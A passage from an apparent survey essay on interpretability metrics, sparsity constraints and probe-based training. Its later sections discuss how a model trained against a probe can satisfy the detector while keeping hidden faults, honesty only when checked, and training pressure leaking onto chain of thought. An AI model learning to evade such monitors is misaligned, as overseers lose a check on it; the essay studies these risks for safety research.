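People can detect all these problems if they see the right inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists two human measures besides the accuracy of predictions. Debugging utility is the probability that people fix a model's error with an explanation, minus the probability that they fix it without one. Consistency is how far different people interpret an explanation in the same way, for which the survey suggests Cohen's kappa,

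$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance.

The narrow horse unit misses most horses, but it would still score very well on consistency because everyone who saw its images would call it "horse". Prediction on ordinary inputs is therefore the better test here. Debugging utility is harder to fake than either, because a label that predicts badly will seldom help anyone repair a model. However, each debugging trial needs a real error and someone able to fix it.

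Human checks cover few units. If 1% of a network's units have a serious fault, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time. Sampling more heavily from the units whose scores rose most during training would help, because exploits are most likely there. The results also have to stay out of the training loop. If developers retrain until the network passes, they are selecting for networks that pass the human test, and a network can pass a small enough test by luck.

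### Better proxies, worse units

SAE designers have long optimised a proxy. They have mostly tried to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, hoping that more monosemantic units would follow. Two popular designs change the activation function for this purpose. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest activations, and JumpReLU removes those below a threshold. The older ReLU design removes only negative values.

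Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether these designs separate the meanings of words better. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as the space that astronauts walk in and the space between someone's teeth. They recorded which SAE unit activated most strongly on the word in each sentence. It should be the same unit when the meaning is the same and a different one when it isn't.

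They counted "same unit, same meaning" as a true positive and computed F1, which combines precision and recall and was also used in the audit of OpenAI's explanations. ReLU scored highest, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, so the designs meant to improve the proxy did worse on this test of meaning. Accuracy rose with SAE size but levelled off at about 64 times as many units as the layer has dimensions.

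The new test also has loopholes. Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activations gets the best possible specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different strongest units, because two random picks from 24,576 units almost never match. They recommend accuracy or F1 to anyone optimising a single number. But F1 can mislead too. An SAE whose strongest unit was always the same would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and hence an F1 of 0.67, without separating any meanings. Its accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance. Some of ReLU's lead in F1 could therefore come from units that respond to a word whatever it means. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that the strongest unit may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. Their comparison covers one layer of GPT-2 small.

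*SAEBench* compares over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight kinds of test. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality, did slightly worse than the leading designs on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, but at typical levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight tests, including absorption and RAVEL. A researcher who chose a design by the trade-off alone would have rejected them.

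As SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 units, their automated interpretability scores generally rose for every design. Absorption also got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs split concepts into narrower pieces. A narrow piece is easy to describe, so its explanation scores well, but the unit for the general concept then misses cases it should cover. Choosing an SAE's size by its interpretability score would therefore favour more absorption, even without training on the score.

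Some *SAEBench* tests have since turned out to be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures, including a version of one test that the suite added later. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures whether switching off a few units removes a bias from a classifier. On synthetic data with known features, it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the units for one category leaves other categories intact. In the common settings that switch off many units, TPP scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Both are among the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so that lead is less secure than it seemed. The findings on absorption and size don't depend on SCR or TPP.

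Chanin scored the same SAE five times with automated interpretability and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single scores have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable. That is precise enough to compare very different SAEs. But when Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka variants three times each, only seven of 34 measures could separate differences between the variants from random variation between training runs, and automated interpretability was not one of them. The rankings from different measures were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for designs that differed more.

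If a held-out score disagrees with another score about a small change, training may have exploited one of them, or both may be mostly noise. Only repeated runs can distinguish these cases. Chanin checked some other measures against known features, but could not do this for automated interpretability because the synthetic features have no meaning that a language model could describe.

### Overoptimisation curves

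The clearest measurements of a proxy failing when it is optimised come from reward models, which predict how much people would like a language model's answer. Developers train the language model to raise this predicted reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a reward model is optimised too much. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

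The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For selection, in which the proxy picks the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

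This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$ fitted better. The curves peaked higher with larger proxies.

Selection is mild because picking the best of $n$ candidates moves the distribution by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. The divergence is 10.3 for the best of 84,000, and squaring the number of candidates only about doubles it. Training can move the distribution further because the number of candidates doesn't limit its divergence.

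Gao and colleagues related their curves to the four variants of Goodhart's law. If informative answers tend to be long, for instance, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimising it then produces longer answers that are no better. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

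*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, fitted the results well across model sizes, levels of judgement noise and optimisation methods. If the gain in reward is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. If the same holds for interpretability, collecting more human answers would make a learned score safer to optimise, but only slowly.

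Reward models are a useful comparison for interpretability scores because both estimate human responses from a limited sample, and both take little enough compute to be optimised against. But in these experiments another model supplied the gold score, so the curves show how one model's judgement diverges from another's, not from a human's. The point at which the gold score peaks for one kind of proxy is also weak evidence of where it would peak for another.

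Plotting interpretability against $\lambda$ would require training networks at several values of $\lambda$ and testing each with people. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues varied $\lambda$ but tracked only the proxy, MonoScore. By the earlier estimate for telling 80% accuracy from 85%, testing five networks would cost about $720. If human accuracy rose and then fell as $\lambda$ increased, the peak would show where to stop increasing it.

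## Building interpretability into the network's structure

MonoLoss puts an interpretability score into the training loss. Designers can instead restrict the network's structure, for example by allowing only a few neurons to be active at once or only a few connections between them. They then train the network for its ordinary task and compute the score only at the end. Because gradient descent never optimizes the score, it doesn't directly push the network to exploit the score's errors.

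Building interpretability into the network's structure removes only part of the optimisation pressure on the score. Designers who try several structures and keep the one that scores best are still optimising for the score, though less strongly than gradient optimisation would. The structural restriction is also a proxy for interpretability. Fewer active neurons or connections should make a network easier to read, but the network still has to do its task, and training may satisfy the restriction while leaving the computation as tangled as before.

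### Activation functions that discourage mixed neurons

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of language models so that neurons compete. They worked on the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the whole layer:

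$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

In a layer of four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 0, 0) become about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). A feature with its own neuron passes through almost intact, and a feature spread over several neurons shrinks. Training therefore favors networks in which each feature has its own neuron.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation. With it, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

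But LayerNorm also undoes much of the suppression. In the example, it turns (3.8, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6), and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). The two lists now have the same overall size, although the activations in the second were only a tenth as strong before LayerNorm. Later layers can therefore still use the spread-out feature, but a person who looks at the activations before LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did, will barely see it.

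Elhage and colleagues judged interpretability by eye. Some of them examined 660 neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 snippets that activated it strongly, and decided whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. With 60 neurons per model, such a difference has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the gain in the largest model could be due to chance. The gap in the smaller models is nearly three standard errors and appeared at all four sizes. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

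To look for hidden features, Elhage and colleagues compared examples at every level of activation, before and after LayerNorm. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The sorting was informal and not blind, so his expectations may have influenced it. They concluded that SoLU makes some features clearer and may make others harder to find than in an ordinary model. They still considered it an improvement, because they could now understand many neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress.

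In a note added after publication, the researchers said they had become more pessimistic about their test, which shows only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it activates strongly. They had hoped that such neurons would usually be monosemantic at weaker activations too, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when someone tries to make the strong activations monosemantic. They now think the test is probably a poor guide for choosing network designs. Keeping interpretability scores out of the training loss did not solve the problem, because choosing designs by this test would still favour those that move the mixing of features into weak activations.

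*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) sets a hard limit on how many neurons can be active. Its language model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, and for every token only the eight strongest in each layer stay active. The others output exactly zero, so later layers can't amplify their signals.

Korznikov and colleagues trained the model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and scored 100 neurons with a detection test, using GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and scorer. GPT-4o-mini classified 86.6% of the texts correctly for this model, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. They call this a 43% improvement, but guessing would get half the answers right. The new model scored 36.6 points above chance and the ordinary model 10.5, a margin about three and a half times as large. An ordinary model with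 equally wide layers reached only 66.7%, so width alone does not explain the result.

The sparse model needs eight times as many MLP neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to measure this trade-off and found that the loss roughly follows

$$L \approx 1.70 \, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $K$ is the number of active neurons and $M$ is the layer's width as a multiple of 256. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 at the same loss therefore requires layers about $8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$ times as wide. Very wide layers also waste neurons: with 16,384 neurons per layer and eight active, nearly 23% almost never activated.

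Korznikov and colleagues chose one of their 35 designs to test because it was sparse and had a low share of dead neurons, so they did not get the high score by picking the best-scoring design. However, their detection test samples active texts in proportion to activation strength, so weak activations, where SoLU's hidden features turned up, have little effect on the score. The models are also tiny, and all 35 share one random seed.

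### Networks with few connections

Even if every neuron is monosemantic, the connections between neurons can be too numerous to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) therefore trains models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. It keeps fewer as training continues, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few of the channels that carry information between layers, which makes it difficult to spread a concept over many channels. The program also limits activations, but less severely, leaving one in four nonzero.

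The models predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that still does the task when everything else is fixed at its average activation. The score is the average number of connections per circuit. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the network did depend on it.

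Some of the 16-fold reduction may follow directly from the constraint, because each connection is a nonzero weight and the constraint removes nonzero weights. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense network has 100 connections between them, while a sparse one might have ten, even if its neurons are no easier to understand. Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as "only a proxy", so they spent about a day working out what each of three circuits computes. They had picked these circuits because they looked simple.

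The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections. One channel detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first channel to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and uses the result as the nesting depth. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

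Gao and colleagues were less successful with complicated tasks, where concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Even the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the string circuit. They think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues see some room for improvement but don't expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones, which rules out building frontier models this way. For a network of a given size, fewer nonzero weights mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and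 colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an open problem in 2026.

A sparse model might instead help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They tried this on two tasks in a four-layer model and call the results preliminary.

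*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a far larger share of the nonzero ones have an explanation in sparse models than in a dense one. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. In a network where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% of the weights would count as interpretable even if none of the nonzero ones had an explanation, so only the share among nonzero weights is informative.

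Some of the benefit of weight sparsity may be available without constraining the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE units. If so, small circuits alone are a weak reason to impose weight sparsity. The stronger reason would be that people can understand the neurons and connections in those circuits, which counting connections does not measure.

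### Training for separate modules

A network might also be easier to study if it consisted of modules that hardly interact. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, divided the inputs and outputs of a layer into four groups and added an "enmeshment loss" to discourage connections between groups. Gradient descent optimises this term, unlike the hard limits above. But the term depends only on how the weights are laid out, and the researchers measured interpretability only at the end.

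Their formula adds up the raw weights within groups and divides by the sum of all weights, so positive and negative weights can cancel. A later paper, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, squares them:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

With $k$ equal groups and random weights, $C$ is about $1/k$, or 0.25 for four groups. In the 2024 experiments, training raised the corresponding measure to 0.99, and the networks performed about as well as before.

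Golechha and colleagues evaluated the 2024 networks with two automated measures on CIFAR-10. For the first, they switched off one group, or all groups but one, and recorded the accuracy for each category. Some groups seemed able to recognise certain categories on their own. For the second, they pruned every weight not needed to recognise a given category. Networks trained without the enmeshment loss kept on average 61% more weights per category.

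Neither measure shows that people would understand the modules better. If a network answered "ship" to every picture when three groups were switched off, it would be right about every ship, and the remaining group would look like a ship detector. The smaller circuits have the same problem as connection counts in weight-sparse models. The enmeshment loss shrinks the weights between groups, which are three quarters of the layer's weights, to almost nothing, so pruning can easily remove them. The network was also very small, with one convolutional layer of 16 filters followed by layers of 64 neurons.

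In July 2025, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the paper, saying that some of their interpretations had been incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well. For corrected results, they referred readers to the later paper, which had extended the method to GPT-2 small. In the February 2025 version of that paper, they still reported that modules specialise. In the revised abstract, they report that the modular networks do not specialise more than ordinary ones but do form smaller circuits, an effect that the training term could have produced almost by itself.

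### Splitting features to improve predictions

In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) judge features by whether separating their meanings improves the network's predictions. They start from QPM, an image classifier whose last step is simple enough to read. Each category usually has at most five features, and its score is the sum of their activations. When the researchers trained a QPM on both bird and car photographs, 50 features had to serve 396 categories, so many features covered both birds and cars.

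A mixed feature does measurable harm because, when it responds to a gull, it also raises the scores of all the car categories that use it. MonoQPM splits such features after training, without changing the weights. For each feature, it takes correctly classified training images from the feature's categories, records how much of each channel inside the network is active, and clusters the images by these patterns. A statistical criterion sets the number of clusters. Each cluster counts as one concept, and each category keeps only the concepts that its own images show. On ImageNet, this gave about five concepts per feature.

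Researchers usually check such concepts against human ones. Norrenbrock and colleagues object that a network may group things differently than people do. For example, a feature might respond to both black and brown things, which the network treats as unrelated. A language-based measure would accept this feature as "dark", but the network might predict better with a separate feature for each color.

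Their test uses conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of categories that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Stray activations make wrong categories look plausible, which enlarges the sets. At a probability of 88% on ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as QPM's. On the mixed dataset, the splits also separated birds from cars perfectly in all three convolutional networks tested, although the method had no information about which collection each picture came from.

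Splitting barely worsens the network's predictions, but QPM's simple last step has a larger effect. On ImageNet, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.96 for the original dense network, 1.35 for QPM and 1.36 for MonoQPM. Splitting reduced fuzziness, which adds up how plausible the wrong categories look, from 20.5 to 16.5, still well above the dense network's 5.5. On bird species, the scores were much closer, at 1.97 for MonoQPM and 2.05 for the dense network.

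Better predictions do not necessarily mean better explanations, partly because MonoQPM uses the category scores to decide which concept is present. It does this to keep the top answer unchanged. If "gull" has the highest score among a feature's categories, the concept assigned to gulls counts as present. When the network answers "gull", saying that the gull concept was active partly repeats that answer instead of giving an independent reason for it. The smaller sets are good evidence that the original features were mixed, but people would still have to look at the separated concepts to find out whether they make sense.

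### What the constraints cost

| Method | What the designers constrain | How they judged interpretability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Neurons in a layer compete | Blind human judgements of the strongest examples | Like a 30–50% smaller model; almost nothing with LayerNorm, but with hidden features |
| Sparse Transformer | Eight active neurons per layer | Detection by a language model | Eight times as many MLP neurons for the same loss |
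| Weight-sparse transformers | As few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero | Circuit size, and three circuits studied by hand | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Enmeshment loss | Few connections between four groups | Accuracy by category, and circuit size | Little loss of performance on CIFAR-10; did not scale well |
| MonoQPM | A few features per category, split after training | Size of prediction sets | Negative log-likelihood of 1.36 on ImageNet, against 0.96 for a dense network |

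Limiting activations seems to have much smaller drawbacks than limiting weights. However, the two language models were trained on different data, and Gao and colleagues tried to explain whole computations, which is harder than describing when single neurons activate. SoLU is the only one of these methods with results at 50 billion parameters, and its benefit was smallest at that size.

A constraint that barely reduces performance may not be preventing features from mixing. If networks mix features because mixing helps them perform, preventing it should make them perform worse. SoLU's drop in performance disappeared when LayerNorm let the suppressed features back in, which Elhage and colleagues took as circumstantial evidence for superposition. A designer whose constraint appears not to reduce performance should therefore check whether the mixing has moved to weak activations or to parts of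 the network that the score doesn't cover. A small network on an easy task may also have had capacity to spare, in which case performance should drop when the designer tries the same constraint on a harder task.

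## Whether interpretability tools should be used in training

Researchers designed MonoLoss and the structural constraints to make networks easier to understand. Developers can also use interpretability tools in training to change a model's behavior, for example to make a chatbot state fewer falsehoods. For this they usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations.

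The simplest kind is linear. From the activations $x$ at one point in the network, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

the estimated probability that the property is present, with the same sigmoid $\sigma$ as in the MIS. To find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, researchers run the model on texts that someone has labelled, say as true or false, and fit the probe to the labels. The model's own weights stay fixed. Because the probe is so simple, it works only if the model already represents the property in a form that is easy to read out.

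In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) lists several ways to use an interpretability tool such as a probe in training. Developers can add the probe's output to the loss and run gradient descent through the probe. They can add it to the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes whole answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, without passing the gradient through the probe. They can also alter the activations during training, for instance by removing the direction for an unwanted concept. With any of these methods, they can refit the tool at regular intervals as the model changes.

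Training a model with a probe for falsehoods succeeds if the model states fewer falsehoods, even if its units remain as hard to understand as before. MonoLoss instead aims to make a network understandable, so it succeeds if people understand the network's units, which researchers can check by asking people.

### Losing an independent check

A model's answers don't always show whether it behaves well for the reasons its developers intended. A probe provides separate evidence, as long as training hasn't rewarded the model for good probe readings. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) notes that a model trained against a detector, such as a probe, can learn to satisfy the detector while keeping the behaviour it was meant to catch. A good reading then no longer helps developers find out whether the behaviour has changed.

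Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022, and in 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on a tool for analysing that method. Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about language models.

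A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that ten of every 100 newly trained models have a hidden fault, and that a probe flags nine of the ten and no sound models. If developers discard the flagged models, one of the remaining 91 is faulty, or about 1%. If they instead train the flagged models until the probe no longer reacts, and this truly repairs a fraction $r$ of them, the number of faulty models among the 100 is

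$$1 + 9(1 - r).$$

That is one if every repair is real, 5.5 on average if half are, and ten if none are. The probe gives the same reading in all three cases, so developers have to learn $r$ another way. Much of the disagreement is about how large $r$ would be and whether anyone could measure it.

The same objection applies to training for understandable units. Training with MonoLoss makes a high MonoScore much weaker evidence that the units are coherent. The problem is less serious in that case because people can look at the units and try to predict their activations. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a model is honest only when it expects to be checked.

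Nanda replies that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. A commenter on his post answers that the order matters, because developers who train on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper level to check.

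Nanda responds that "internals" covers many tools, which need not all fail together. If linear probes stop working, non-linear probes or activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) may still work. He also doubts that there is much to protect yet. In February 2026 he wrote that he did not trust any existing lie detector, and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments was still experimental. This weakens the case against researching the technique more than the case against using it, since developers may later depend on tools that work poorly now.

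Nanda worries more about refitting the probe during training than about leaving it fixed. If the probe is fixed, he expects that researchers could probably fit a new one afterwards. Repeated refitting puts pressure on the model to become harder for probes in general to read. One commenter disagrees, arguing that a model whose representation has shifted once, while staying readable to a linear probe, will probably keep shifting in the same way. Nanda presents his view as an intuition that needs testing.

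### Goodfire's proposal

The interpretability company Goodfire wants to use such tools throughout training. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) starts from the fact that every training text teaches a model several things at once. In its example, a text does basic mathematics in the speech of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also learns to talk like a pirate. To see what the text would teach, Goodfire divides the gradient among SAE units. In symbols, the share of unit $k$ over a text of $T$ tokens is

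$$c_k = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{k,t} \, (d_k \cdot g_t),$$

where $a_{k,t}$ is the unit's activation at token $t$, $d_k$ is its direction in activation space, and $g_t$ is the gradient at that token. Someone could then read the units' automated labels, keep the changes related to mathematics and reject those related to pirates. A language model working from written principles could also make the choice for every text.

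This would make the quality of automated explanations much more important. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, half of the phrases that activated OpenAI's best-explained neurons did not fit the neurons' explanations. If SAE labels had similar gaps, a developer who rejected the unit labelled "pirate speech" could leave much of the pirate speech in place and discard something useful. Goodfire also reports that simply deleting the unwanted directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns another way to express the concept. It says better algorithms exist and cites gradient routing and concept ablation fine-tuning among its inspirations.

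The essay set off a debate on the forum LessWrong, where Satya Benson asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. One commenter thought that choosing among parts of the gradient might differ from penalising a bad reading. Another replied that this would make a difference only if people could correctly interpret every part. SAEs are far from that standard, because they do not even reconstruct all of a model's activations.

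To preserve an independent check, Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. It traces the idea of interpretability as a "test set" to Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Tools used in training must take little compute because they run on every batch, so SAEs would suit. Developers need to examine a model thoroughly only once before deployment, so they could use more compute-intensive methods there, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model at length.

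The proposal depends on the two sets of tools failing independently. The essay concedes that the most successful tools so far all rely on one assumption about how networks represent concepts, so it puts more hope in flexible tools such as activation oracles. It calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive tests before anyone used them on a frontier model. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a later review of the experiments, accepts training on internals if developers keep uncorrelated measures for validation. It adds that measures can be correlated because they share blind spots from the start or because they degrade together when training targets one of them. Comparing two tools on ordinary models could reveal shared blind spots, but finding out whether the tools degrade together requires training against one and monitoring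 the other.

Developers also have to keep the test tools out of training in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses how Anthropic unintentionally trained on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Redwood Research warns that there are many ways to accidentally put training pressure on properties that developers meant to hold out. Developers could make the same kind of mistake when trying to keep test tools separate from training tools.

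### A reward probe on a frozen copy

Goodfire's other reply is that a probe can keep working when it is used in training. The experiment behind this claim, reported by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) in *Features as Rewards*, aimed to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Their dataset had about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to decide which were false. The researchers then fitted probes to Gemma's activations to reproduce these judgements.

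Two probes monitor each answer. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. If that probability is high, Gemma receives the claim again in a separate context and maintains, retracts or corrects it. Two reward probes then estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the problem. The reward is the probe's estimate multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so a response has to score well on all three.

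During training, the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processes the trained model's text. Each probe's estimate for a given text therefore stays the same, even if training changes the trained model's own activations.

After 360 training steps, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of this reduction comes from the model correcting its answers. For every 100 false claims by the original Gemma, the trained model makes about 90 without corrections. Inserting corrections while the model is still writing makes the rest of the answer more accurate and prevents another 35. The corrections themselves resolve 13 more, which leaves 42. These results require the model to write 32 versions of each correction, and the system uses the reward probes to choose among them. Without training, Gemma produced roughly 30% fewer hallucinations when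 it had the same monitoring and corrections were inserted.

The monitoring also caught only 56% of the false claims in these answers, though 85% of the claims it flagged were false. Of the false claims the monitoring caught, the model properly corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%.

The gains do not seem to come from making fewer claims. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer when working alone, and the original made 63.6. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one point of the original's, except for a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 steps cost roughly $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. A developer would have a strong financial reason to use probes even if the safety question remained open.

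Prasad and colleagues tested whether training had made the reward probes unreliable by running them on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. The shares of claims that the model properly corrected or retracted hardly changed. This is encouraging because the model was trained to raise these probes' output, but the comparison covers a single training run.

Goodfire's essay describes the result more broadly, reporting that the method holds up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and that the probe "can still detect hallucinations" in the trained model. In the paper, the monitoring probes detect hallucinations. Training never rewarded the model for their output, so Prasad and colleagues had expected them to keep working. Only the test on the reward probes, which grade corrections, shows whether a probe keeps working when it is used as a training target.

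Using Gemini both to label the probes' training data and to judge the final answers also limits what the experiment can show. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of false claim, the probes learn the mistake and the evaluation misses it. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by auditing the labels by hand. They also acknowledge that the probes might stop working under further optimisation.

Hallucinations are also a favourable case because anyone can look up a factual claim without examining the model's activations, so the researchers had an outside estimate of $r$ in the calculation above. Nobody could look up a hidden motive. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* suggests that the result was also good because a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit what it doesn't. The same design might not work if good behaviour were much harder to learn.

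In its summary of the paper, Goodfire calls the work its first concrete demonstration of intentional design. But the experiment uses probes to reward whole responses and does not select among parts of the gradient, so it provides no evidence about the pirate example. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. All the paper's authors work there, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company announced its intentional-design agenda along with a $150 million fundraise at a $1.25 billion valuation. On its home page, Goodfire advertises the 58% figure alongside Silico, its platform for designing models. In July 2026 Goodfire described a reproduction of the method on Silico, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the platform would be more convincing.

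### Rewards that leave beliefs alone

Byrnes looks to the human brain for a safer arrangement. He points out that people feel compassion when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. The brain's reward must therefore depend on what a person believes, so the reward works as a kind of interpretability tool inside a learning system. Yet compassion doesn't usually fade as people get older.

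His explanation is that the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. In his simplified model, desires assign a value to a thought as a weighted sum,

$$v = w \cdot b,$$

where $b$ is the thought as the belief system represents it and $w$ holds the desires. Rewards change $w$, while failed predictions change $b$. Since the tool reads $b$, rewards create no gradient that would make its readings less faithful. In a correction of 13 February 2026, Byrnes added that this was oversimplified, because rewards can still affect which thoughts recur. He considers the approach worth studying but possibly unworkable.

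The frozen copy of Gemma has a similar advantage during training, since rewards cannot change the activations that the probe reads. This advantage is lost when developers want to examine the finished model, because training has changed its activations. Language models also have no known division between beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested using gradient routing to confine the updates from an interpretability reward to the parameters responsible for desires, but noted that such parameters may not exist.

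### Missing concepts

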